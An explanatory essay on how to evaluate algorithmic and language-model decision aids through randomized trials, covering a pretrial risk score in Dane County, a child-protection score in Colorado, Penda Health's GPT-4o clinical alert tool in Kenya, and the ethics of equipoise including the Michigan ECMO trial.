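No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone. When the PSA and the commissioner agree, they are both right or both wrong, so comparing them depends only on the cases where they disagree. The records show who reoffended in the 195 cases where the commissioner granted a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, but they can't show who would have reoffended on a signature bond in the 89 cases where he imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond.

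The published counts don't show how many of the 195 reoffended, but suppose 60 did. Following the PSA would have avoided those 60 misses but imposed needless bail on the other 135. If none of the 89 would have reoffended, following the PSA would also have spared them all needless bail, resulting in 14 fewer errors than the commissioner made. If all 89 would have reoffended, it would have resulted in 164 more errors. Across the 943 cases, the PSA's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.5 percentage points lower than the commissioner's to 17 points higher. Following the PSA would certainly lead to more needless bail, by 46 to 135 cases, but it could lead to more or fewer misses.

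The other half of the trial narrows this range from 19 points to about 15. In this half, the commissioner saw the printout and imposed cash bail against the PSA's advice in only 70 cases, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because cases were assigned to the two halves at random, the analyst can use the outcomes observed in this half to make up for some of those missing from the other.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' real results follow the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the commissioner's decisions did, while the difference in misses was generally not significant. They conclude that the PSA is less accurate than the human, but for the whole sample this depends on how much weight a needless bail gets relative to a miss. The commissioner is clearly better only if that weight is at least 1.78. With equal weights, neither is clearly better,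 and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The method can also assess an algorithm that was not used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the PSA's inputs for each case and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the commissioner. This is little evidence about newer models, but researchers could test those on the same records without another trial, much as Stripe can test a new fraud model on old reversals.

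They also looked for a rule about when to show the printout. The best rule they found would show it only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, and would lower the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized access to a risk score in a Colorado county and got a more encouraging result. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30% of reports. When it doesn't, the family often never learns of the report, so it could hardly have opted out of the trial.

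The algorithm scores each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years. That likelihood is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. The score is based mainly on the household's past dealings with child protection and does not use the new report.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized 4,681 children by household. The child-protection team could look up the risk score for children in one group but not the other, and made the decisions for both groups. Children stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, whereas people in Dane County could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

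To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the random draw. Children in the group without the score averaged 0.166 injury admissions, and the average in the group with the score was 0.034 (21%) lower. The p-value is 0.068, and the 95% interval runs from about 43% lower to about 2% higher. In an earlier version of the study, from January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% reduction.

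Their main measure is an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, substance exposure and visits that doctors coded as maltreatment. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. All six fell, though none significantly at the usual 5% level. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%. That difference is much clearer, but they had not planned the comparison. So the evidence that the score protected children is promising but not conclusive.

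For 11% of the children in the group with the score, workers tried to look it up but a temporary fault prevented them. Those children fared about as well as children in the group without the score, as one would expect if the score made the difference, but there were too few of them to show much either way.

Workers who saw the score investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children, yet they picked out more of the children who later came to harm. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score summarized the family's history, so workers could focus more on the new report, especially on changes in the family's circumstances. In Dane County, by contrast, judges' decisions moved towards the algorithm's advice and outcomes stayed the same. How often people follow advice is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

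Access to the score may also have reduced unequal treatment. When teams couldn't see the score, the investigation rate for Black children with below-median scores was 60 percentage points higher than for other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when teams could see it. However, the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

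If the 21% estimate is correct, the roughly 2,300 children in the group without the score would have had about 80 fewer injury admissions with it. The interval around that number runs from slightly below zero to about 165. Nobody could have known this before the trial, and people disagreed about whether such tools would help or entrench bias. The children in the group without the score received the agency's usual service, and the county made the score available for every child when the trial ended.

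*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who received the score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in repeat reports, which they consider a noisy measure because reports depend on who is in contact with the family. Both trials suggest a benefit, but Northampton supervisors apparently acted on high scores in a way that the Colorado teams did not.

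### Why the verdicts differ

Danser and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for the lack of effect in Dane County, which is that bail deters so few people that better bail decisions could hardly change the outcomes. In child protection, choosing the right families to investigate may matter more, because an investigation can lead to services or to a child's removal.

The other explanation is that the PSA was bad at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones. People with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and the high scorers among them more often had to post cash bail, which may have led them to miss fewer dates. But if bail deters hardly anyone, it can't have made much difference. The Colorado score was more informative. A child who went into foster care had a higher score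 than one who did not about 76% of the time. The score also predicted harm in the hospital records, which its developers had not used.

The two trials also differ in who made the decisions. In Dane County, one judge made nearly all of them, and another might have used the same printout better or worse. In Colorado, about 170 workers took part and always decided in teams, and Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have helped.

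Luck could explain part of the difference, since the Colorado result is only just significant. But if the 21% estimate is about right, luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because a 21% fall in new crime in Dane County would have been nearly 6 percentage points, and Danser and colleagues would almost certainly have detected that.

### What half exposure does to a judge

In both trials, the same people decided cases with and without the score, so seeing the score in one case could change how they handled the next.

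Commissioner Hanson said that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he believed he could partly guess the scores on missing printouts, although the staff who prepared them had access to more records than he did. If he acted on those guesses, his decisions without the printout would have become more like his decisions with it, and the trial would understate the printout's effect. Guessing was easier when someone came back after another arrest, because he might remember an earlier printout. Greiner and colleagues have since run trials in another state that randomize people rather than hearings. This addresses the problem of repeat defendants, but a judge who has learned how the formula works could still guess the scores.

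In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model how a judge's response to risk scores depends on how often she sees them. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore a score that is available for only half of them. In their model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation she would otherwise reject is b + a × (share of past cases with a score). If always following the recommendations would raise the rate of cash bail by ρ, a trial that shows scores in half of each judge's cases underestimates the effect of showing them in all cases by aρ/2.

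The Dane County commissioner saw scores in half his cases and gave way to them in about a fifth of disagreements. If his willingness to give way were proportional to how often he saw a score (b = 0), he would have given way in about two-fifths of disagreements had he seen one at every hearing. Disagreement would then have fallen by about 11 percentage points instead of 5.6.

Exposure may also have the opposite effect. Raji and Liu describe judges who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and discount them as they accumulate. In that case, a trial that provides scores in half the cases overestimates their effect. In a third version of the model, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes.

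An earlier analysis of the Dane County data tested for spillovers between cases and found none. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected a spillover that depends on the share of cases with a printout. It shuffled the order of cases with and without a printout but kept their proportions the same. After the first few weeks, the commissioner would have seen a printout in about half his cases in any order, so the effect on him would have been constant and the shuffling would not have revealed it.

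Raji and Liu's own evidence comes from simulation. They added simulated judges, who behave as the model assumes, to the Dane County cases. Reassigning the scores among judges could change the estimated effect as much as tenfold for some groups and hardly at all for others. This shows how large the problem could be, but not that any real judge behaves this way. Raji and Liu recommend randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges see the score much more often than others. In the simplest version, one judge always sees it and another never does.

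Grimon and Mills checked for two kinds of spillover. The score might have drawn investigators' limited time away from children whose reports came without one. Those children would then have done worse on days when more of the other reports had scores. They found no sign of this, though their confidence intervals were wide. They also checked whether workers learned from the score over time and applied the lessons to everyone, which would have made the two groups more alike. The effect on harm was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and vanished in the last, when little time was left for hospital visits to occur. In interviews, workers said they had not consciously changed how they handled reports without a score.

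*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that trials of this kind tend to mix together. Suppose that, six months into a trial, workers who have never had the risk score make errors in 20% of cases, workers who get it for the first time that day in 18%, and workers who have had it throughout in 15%. Workers who had it until that day make errors in 24% of cases without it, because they are out of practice.

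The immediate effect of the score is then a fall of 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%. The habituation effect, from workers getting used to the score, is a further fall of 3 points, to 15%. Together they make up the global effect, a fall of 5 points, which is what an agency wants to know before adopting the score. The skilling effect compares workers who have just lost the score with those who never had it, and is a rise of 4 points here.

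Case-by-case withholding can't separate these effects. If the agency showed the score in nearly every case and withheld it in a few, it would compare error rates close to 15% and 24%. It would conclude that the score prevents 9 errors per 100 cases, although adopting it prevented only 5. The other 4 would be errors that workers make because they have come to depend on the score. A small exploration share therefore shows how people would work if the software suddenly failed, which may be quite different from how they worked before they had it.

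Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour over time. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomizes decision-makers. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Comparing these groups at the same point in time gives all four effects without the bias. The estimates are noisier, however, and an agency that wants only the global effect can estimate it more precisely by giving some decision-makers the algorithm throughout and others not at all. Either design needs a fair number of decision-makers, so neither would have worked in Dane County, where one commissioner heard nearly every case.

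## A language model's advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its more than 100 clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and usually treat patients without a doctor to consult. There are enough of them to randomize, and in each of two studies in 2025, about half, chosen at random, had an AI tool.

The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the software the officer uses to write up the visit. Whenever she finishes a field, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour and a short explanation. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice she can open or ignore, and red means a critical problem and opens a window she has to acknowledge. She makes every decision herself. An older version gave advice only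 on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

### The rollout of early 2025

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first comparison, which covered about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Because its clinics serve different populations, Penda randomized within each clinic, assigning half of the clinicians to AI Consult. Some staff left before the comparison began, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those 49, GPT-4o still checked the records, but the software stored the alerts without showing them to anyone ("shadow mode").

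To count errors, the researchers gave 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. OpenAI selected the physicians, who knew nothing about the tool or the study. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Adjusting for the fact that each clinician saw many patients barely changed either figure. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

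Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was an error was only 22% to 29% of the way from chance to perfect. Such disagreement affects both groups alike, so it makes a difference between them harder to detect rather than creating one. A bigger concern may be that OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool did little at first. According to the stored alerts, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved in the early weeks, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how often they each left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. During the first month, treatment errors were only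 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the tool combined with substantial coaching and feedback.

The clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the rest. Because Penda randomized clinicians rather than visits, this learning was mostly limited to the group with the tool, although one clinician reported "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

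Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, but about 60% didn't respond. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stored alerts from the group without the tool included several for a young adult with chest pain who later died, which raises the question of whether withholding the tool was ethical. However, an infant in the group with the tool also died, after red alerts that the clinician may not have seen.

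### The trial in *Nature Medicine*

Four days after the rollout ended, a formal trial began in all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same software without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no role in the trial.

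Officers and patients gave written consent. Patients knew that the study involved an AI tool, but not whether their own officer had it. Research assistants, who also didn't know, phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported problem. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

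Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Given that interval, the tool may have prevented a large share of failures or may have prevented none. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, too few for a useful comparison.

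The written records improved much more clearly. The panel graded 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for the completeness of the notes.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716. At least 289 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed the advice in part, since the other two groups made up only 427 cases. Partly following the advice was therefore a bigger problem than ignoring it, which accounted for at most 232 unjustified responses.

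A sample of red alerts can't show how often the tool marked a bad plan green. In the earlier rollout, the physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green.

A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues counted 45 violations, about 1% of the control group's visits, so the error is very unlikely to have hidden a benefit. Earlier exposure may have mattered more. Penda has just over 100 clinical officers, so many in the control group had presumably used the tool during the rollout. The trial would understate the tool's effect if they remembered what they had learned from it, and overstate the effect if they had come to depend on the alerts, like the workers in Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect.

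### More failures but lower odds

Two accounts of the trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw rates, which are slightly worse with the tool. A report by the radio station WEMU, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

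The two figures can differ in direction because the patients were unevenly spread. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the totals partly reflect where each group's patients happened to go. Invented figures for two clinics show how this can reverse the result:

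| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool does better in each clinic and worse overall, because most of the patients treated with it went to the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues dealt with it by using a model with a separate underlying failure rate for each clinic and each officer. One busy officer with unusual patients therefore sways the result less than he would in a simple count.

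The adjusted ratio is probably the better guide, but it is based on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and fewer than two per officer. That is too few for the model to estimate each clinic's and officer's underlying rate well. In a related analysis, the tool appeared to help in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all 16, which makes this agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

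This kind of unevenness is one of the drawbacks of cluster randomization, because when chance assigns only 103 officers, a few busy ones can skew the groups. Randomizing within each clinic helps. Penda did this in the rollout, and each of its three regions made up a fairly similar share of the visits in both groups.

### How many patients a clear answer would take

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The rollout gave little reason to expect such a large effect. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and all errors were equally dangerous, cutting errors by 13%, as in the rollout, would cut failures from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Some patients fail to recover even with the right treatment, so a fall to 1.8% seems a reasonable guess, unless the tool is especially good at preventing the dangerous errors.

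The calculation of how many patients it would take to detect that fall is the author's own arithmetic, not the trial's. For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of patients per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% probability that the trial detects the effect if it exists. With rates of 2.0% and 1.8%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0373 / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group and 146,000 in all. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes only about 2,300 per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a difference one-fifth as large requires at least 25 times as many patients.

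These numbers assume that each patient is randomized separately. Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per officer and multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for similarities between patients who see the same officer. The width of the published interval suggests that this multiplier was about right. With the same multiplier, detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 110,000 patients per group and roughly 2,400 officers in total.

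Penda couldn't make up for having too few officers by having each one see more patients. A multiplier of 1.5 at 90 patients per officer implies that differences between officers account for about 0.56% of the variation in outcomes (0.5 / 89). One officer's patients therefore provide no more information than about 178 independent patients (1 / 0.0056), however many the officer sees. All 103 officers together could provide no more information than about 18,000 independent patients, and the trial would need 146,000. Reaching that number would take more than 800 officers, even if each could see unlimited patients.

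Agweyu and colleagues report that, based on simulations run after the first results, more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people. This is close to the 146,000 above, although the assumptions may differ. The trial enrolled about 800 patients a week, so reaching 139,000 would have taken more than three years. After discussing the cost and logistics with the other organizations involved, the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

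The trial makes very large benefits unlikely, because its estimate of the difference ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. But even if the tool lowers the odds of failure by 23%, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant effect.

### Expert grades and patients' health

Better notes and treatment plans may not make primary care patients noticeably healthier. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's press release that many patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Penda's figures are consistent with this. If physicians find treatment errors in about 57% of visits and treatment fails in about 2%, then at least 96% of visits with an error don't end in failure.

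Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri is sure she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his symptoms had cleared up within 14 days, a trial like this one might have counted his treatment as a success despite the missed defect.

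Another possibility is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Physicians who read only the record can't easily tell whether an officer examined the patient more thoroughly or just described the same examination more fully. By the end of the rollout, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. In the trial, more specific measures of care hardly changed. Officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the patients assessed, compared with 5.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients, but the blood pressure comparison covered about 5,600.

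Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the notes from the rollout. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be explained by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, so another may have graded them too favorably.

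Outcomes that depend on what patients do can be misleading too. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Presumably some patients wanted a medicine they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it. A tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to go to another clinic. It could also lead officers to explain more clearly when to come back, and a patient who follows that advice and returns because she is still ill counts as a treatment failure.

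### An old model by the time of publication

The results appeared nearly a year after the last patient enrolled. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), published six days after enrolment ended, reports that the rollout used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. By then, OpenAI's newer model o3 had scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of medical ability. Agweyu and colleagues list a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so the model may have changed during the trial. They present their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

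A trial of 139,000 patients would make this problem worse. The researchers would have to either keep an outdated model running for years or replace it along the way, in which case the result would be an average over several models.

Some of the evidence will stay useful after the model is replaced. A new model doesn't change how rarely treatment fails in these clinics or how much officers differ, so the next trial can use those figures in its planning. Officers may also respond to red alerts in much the same way. They fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, most of which the panel had judged safe, and a better model won't help much if officers keep following its advice only in part.

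Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymized notes, alerts and outcomes for the 2,000 graded visits. Researchers could run a newer model on those notes, as Penda did in shadow mode, and ask physicians to compare its alerts with GPT-4o's. But this wouldn't show how officers would have responded to the new alerts. Half of the notes would also be a poor test of a newer model, because officers had already revised them on GPT-4o's advice.

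### Two plans for the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a study without a control group. In the study, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. Nobody carried out either plan. A physician examined and treated the patient independently, then rated the two plans without being told which was which.

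The study randomized only which plan the physician read first. A software error put the original plan first for the early patients, so Abaluck and colleagues used physicians' ratings only for later patients.

The design partly avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference because a health worker can decide on a plan for the same patient twice, first without advice and then with it. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so differences between patients, clinics and health workers largely cancel. Physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in 0.9 percentage points fewer of the revised ones, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That estimate comes from 450 patients, whereas comparing separate groups of patients with the same precision would take about 3,600.

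The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The treating physicians saw little improvement. They judged that the share of plans missing a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but that the revised plans included more tests of no clinical use.

Academic physicians read the notes for 59 of the patients, and the share of plans in which they found an error fell by 16 points, from 63%. The physicians who had treated those patients reported a fall of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the original plan had a serious error or its rating changed a lot, so they were not typical. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the model often flagged despite instructions to treat it as a low priority.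 The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known from meeting the patients that stronger treatment wouldn't work. Either way, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the better grades in Kenya, which also came from physicians who hadn't met the patients.

Laboratory tests provided a check on the plans that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Of 49 patients with anaemia, 4 would have been tested for it under the original plans and 5 under the revised plans, even though the revised plans included 27 more anaemia tests overall. The treating physicians ordered tests for only 4 of the 49, so a plan that matches the physician's isn't necessarily a good one.

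The health workers weren't very good at choosing which advice to follow. About 53% of all the model's suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the suggestions the health workers followed.

A physician treated every patient in the study, so none went without advice that might have helped, and none had to rely on a language model. But since nobody carried out the plans, the study can't show whether patients would have recovered faster under the revised ones. The health workers also weren't in their usual situation, because they knew that their plans would have no consequences, and patients couldn't press them for medicines.

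The comparison also can't measure what health workers learn over time. If the model's comments on Monday's patients improve the first drafts on Tuesday, the difference between first and revised plans shrinks, even though the tool is helping more. Conversely, a health worker who expects a second opinion may put less effort into her first draft, which would exaggerate the benefit of the advice.

A clinic could combine the two designs. Each officer would enter her plan before seeing any advice, and the software would then show the advice only to officers randomly assigned to receive it. The initial plans would show how much officers learn and which plans the advice changes, and the patients' recovery would show whether those changes matter. The extra step would take time, though, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour.

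## When withholding advice is ethical: newborn life support and kidney alerts

When Penda randomized its AI tool, it withheld alerts that might have helped some patients, because nobody knew whether the tool improved patients' health. Many people would say that a clinic with a promising tool should use it for everyone. Researchers and philosophers have argued about that view for decades, mostly for drugs and operations. They disagree about who has to be uncertain before a clinic may assign patients' care at random.

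### Who has to be undecided

In his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*, the legal scholar Charles Fried used the word equipoise for genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. According to *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), he held that a doctor may offer her patient a place in a trial only if the doctor herself is uncertain which treatment is better. The reasoning is that she owes each patient the treatment she believes is best, so she can leave the choice to chance only when she has no such belief.

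Freedman (1987) pointed out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that few trials could meet this standard for long. People who plan a trial usually have some reason to think the new treatment is better, and early results tip the balance further. The first pair of patients contributes as much to the statistical evidence as the last, so a researcher who has doubts about enrolling the last pair should have had them after the first. In many trials, a separate committee monitors the results and keeps them from the investigators. Freedman thought this didn't solve the problem, because a doctor who agrees not to look at relevant results is like one who never calls the laboratory about a patient's test. Fried's standard would also have kept Commissioner Hanson out of the Dane County trial, since he was already convinced that the risk score helped.

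Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires uncertainty among experts as a group, not in each doctor. Experts must disagree about the treatments when the trial starts, and the trial must be designed so that, if it succeeds, it can reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement. A doctor may then take part even if she would want the new treatment for her own family, provided she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the other one. Freedman argued that good medicine is what the profession can agree on from public evidence. A medical licence certifies that a doctor has learned this shared knowledge, not that she guesses well. If her preference is strong and based on more than a hunch, she may have to tell the patient, who can decline to take part.

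This defends the doctor better than it defends the deal offered to the patient. If a doctor's hunches are right more often than not, ignoring them leaves her patients slightly worse off on average. Freedman would reply that doctors' hunches differ, and that the patient could just as easily have seen a colleague with the opposite hunch.

In the early 2000s, the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected Fried and Freedman's shared assumption that research ethics should be based on the duties of treatment. They argued that a doctor treating a patient aims at that patient's good, whereas a researcher aims to answer a question for the benefit of future patients. On their view, a trial is acceptable if the question is worth answering, the risks are limited and in proportion to the value of the knowledge, and the participants consent. These conditions can justify giving some people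 a placebo even when an effective treatment exists, if going without it for a few weeks does no lasting harm.

Suppose a hospital wants to withhold an AI system's advice in half of its cases. Under Fried's rule, each doctor would have to be undecided about whether the advice helps. Freedman would allow the trial while experts disagree, whatever the individual doctors think, but not if the trial is too small to change anyone's mind. Miller and Brody might allow it even after experts agree that the advice helps slightly, to measure how much. They would not allow it if patients were likely to die without the advice.

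Miller and Brody's position is harder to apply when the researcher and the doctor are the same person. Withholding AI advice usually takes place in ordinary care, among people who came to be treated. They may reasonably expect the duties of treatment to apply, even if they signed a form. (The next section takes up consent.)

### One infant on conventional care

In the 1980s, doctors faced this problem with a treatment rather than advice. The treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), uses a simplified heart-lung machine. A pump draws blood from a large vein, passes it through a membrane that adds oxygen, and returns it to the body so that a newborn's damaged lungs can rest. The risks include bleeding in the brain, because the infant needs drugs that stop the blood from clotting. By 1985, several hospitals had reported that 80% or more of the infants they treated with ECMO survived.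 They would have expected about 20% of these infants to survive on a ventilator and drugs.

*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a University of Michigan trial designed to limit the number of infants who went without ECMO. Its "randomized play-the-winner" rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, the statistician draws a ball, assigns that treatment and puts the ball back. The statistician then adds a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies. The treatment that is doing better therefore becomes more likely for the next infant.

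| Infant | Balls in the urn (ECMO, conventional) | Chance of conventional care | Treatment drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | ECMO | survived |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 33% | conventional | died |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 25% | ECMO | survived |
| 10 | 10, 1 | 9% | ECMO | survived |

Randomization was to stop once the statistician had added ten balls of one kind. Every result added an ECMO ball, so randomization stopped after ten infants. Two more infants then received ECMO without a draw. All eleven infants who had ECMO survived to leave hospital, although three died later. The one infant on conventional care died.

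Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO improves survival. Many others disagreed, and *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reviews their objections. Critics noted that the only infant given conventional care was the most severely ill in the study. The claim that such infants usually died without ECMO came from the hospital's past experience, and the published report did not include records of that experience. Another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation. Ware and a colleague also objected that if the two treatments had been equally good, the trial's rule for choosing a winner would have picked ECMO half the time.

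In a comment published with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry rejected this last objection because the 50% figure is an average over all the results the trial might have produced. He wanted to judge the evidence by the results it did produce, which he found ample when combined with the earlier records.

The lopsided split was partly bad luck, but the design made it likely. If every infant survives on ECMO and dies without it, each result adds an ECMO ball, and the expected number of infants on conventional care among the first ten is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about 2. There is about a 36% chance that at most one of the ten gets conventional care. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have begun with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, that chance falls to about 13%, and the expected number on conventional care rises to about 3. On these assumptions,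 starting with three pairs would have led to one more death on average but made a usable comparison much more likely.

The Michigan design is therefore doubtful under Freedman's second condition, even though it was kinder to the infants in the trial. Its designers expected a huge difference in survival and accepted that, if they were right, there was more than a one-in-three chance of having almost no infants to compare with those given ECMO.

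### Four deaths in Boston and 54 in Britain

Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston thought the Michigan result did not justify using ECMO routinely, but they worried that another trial would lead to deaths. They decided to randomize infants in balanced blocks of four until the fourth death in either group, then give every later infant the other treatment.

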